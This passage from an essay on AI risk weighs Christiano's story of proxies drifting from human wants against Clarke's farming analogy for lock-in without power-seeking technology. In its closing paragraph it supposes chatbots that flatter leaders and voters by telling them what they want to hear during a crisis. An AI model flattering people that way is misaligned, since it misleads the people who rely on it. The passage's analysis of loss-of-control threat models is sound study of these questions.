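This concession leaves a large gap between the chatbot episodes and catastrophe. In these cases, the resistance to correction came from people, including users attached to a chatbot, executives with growth targets and legislators who removed stricter rules from a bill. In the public record of these cases, no chatbot prevented its developer from changing or retiring it. The episodes therefore resemble the first half of Christiano's story, in which proxies drift away from what people want, but provide almost no evidence about the second half, in which people can no longer correct the drift.

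The best reply is Clarke's point that harmful arrangements have lasted a very long time without any power-seeking technology. Farming arguably made life worse for thousands of years by bringing epidemics, harder labour and a poorer diet, although researchers disagree about some of the evidence. Communities adopted it anyway, because farmers could support larger populations and overpower their neighbours. After some generations, these communities could no longer have fed themselves by hunting and gathering, and they had probably lost many of the necessary skills.

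The farming example shows that competition and dependence can trap people for a very long time, but not that the trap is permanent. The farmers themselves forced out the hunter-gatherers, so someone who makes the power-seeking objection could fairly answer that the displacement still came from a struggle for power, only between people.

Clarke also mentions a more modest danger that doesn't depend on lock-in. Optimizing for bad proxies could leave society less able to handle other threats. His example is a health algorithm that minimizes short-term deaths in a pandemic by recommending a complete lockdown, which ends up causing more deaths through its effects on mental health and the economy. Chatbots that told leaders and voters what they wanted to hear could do similar damage in a crisis, even if developers could still correct them all.
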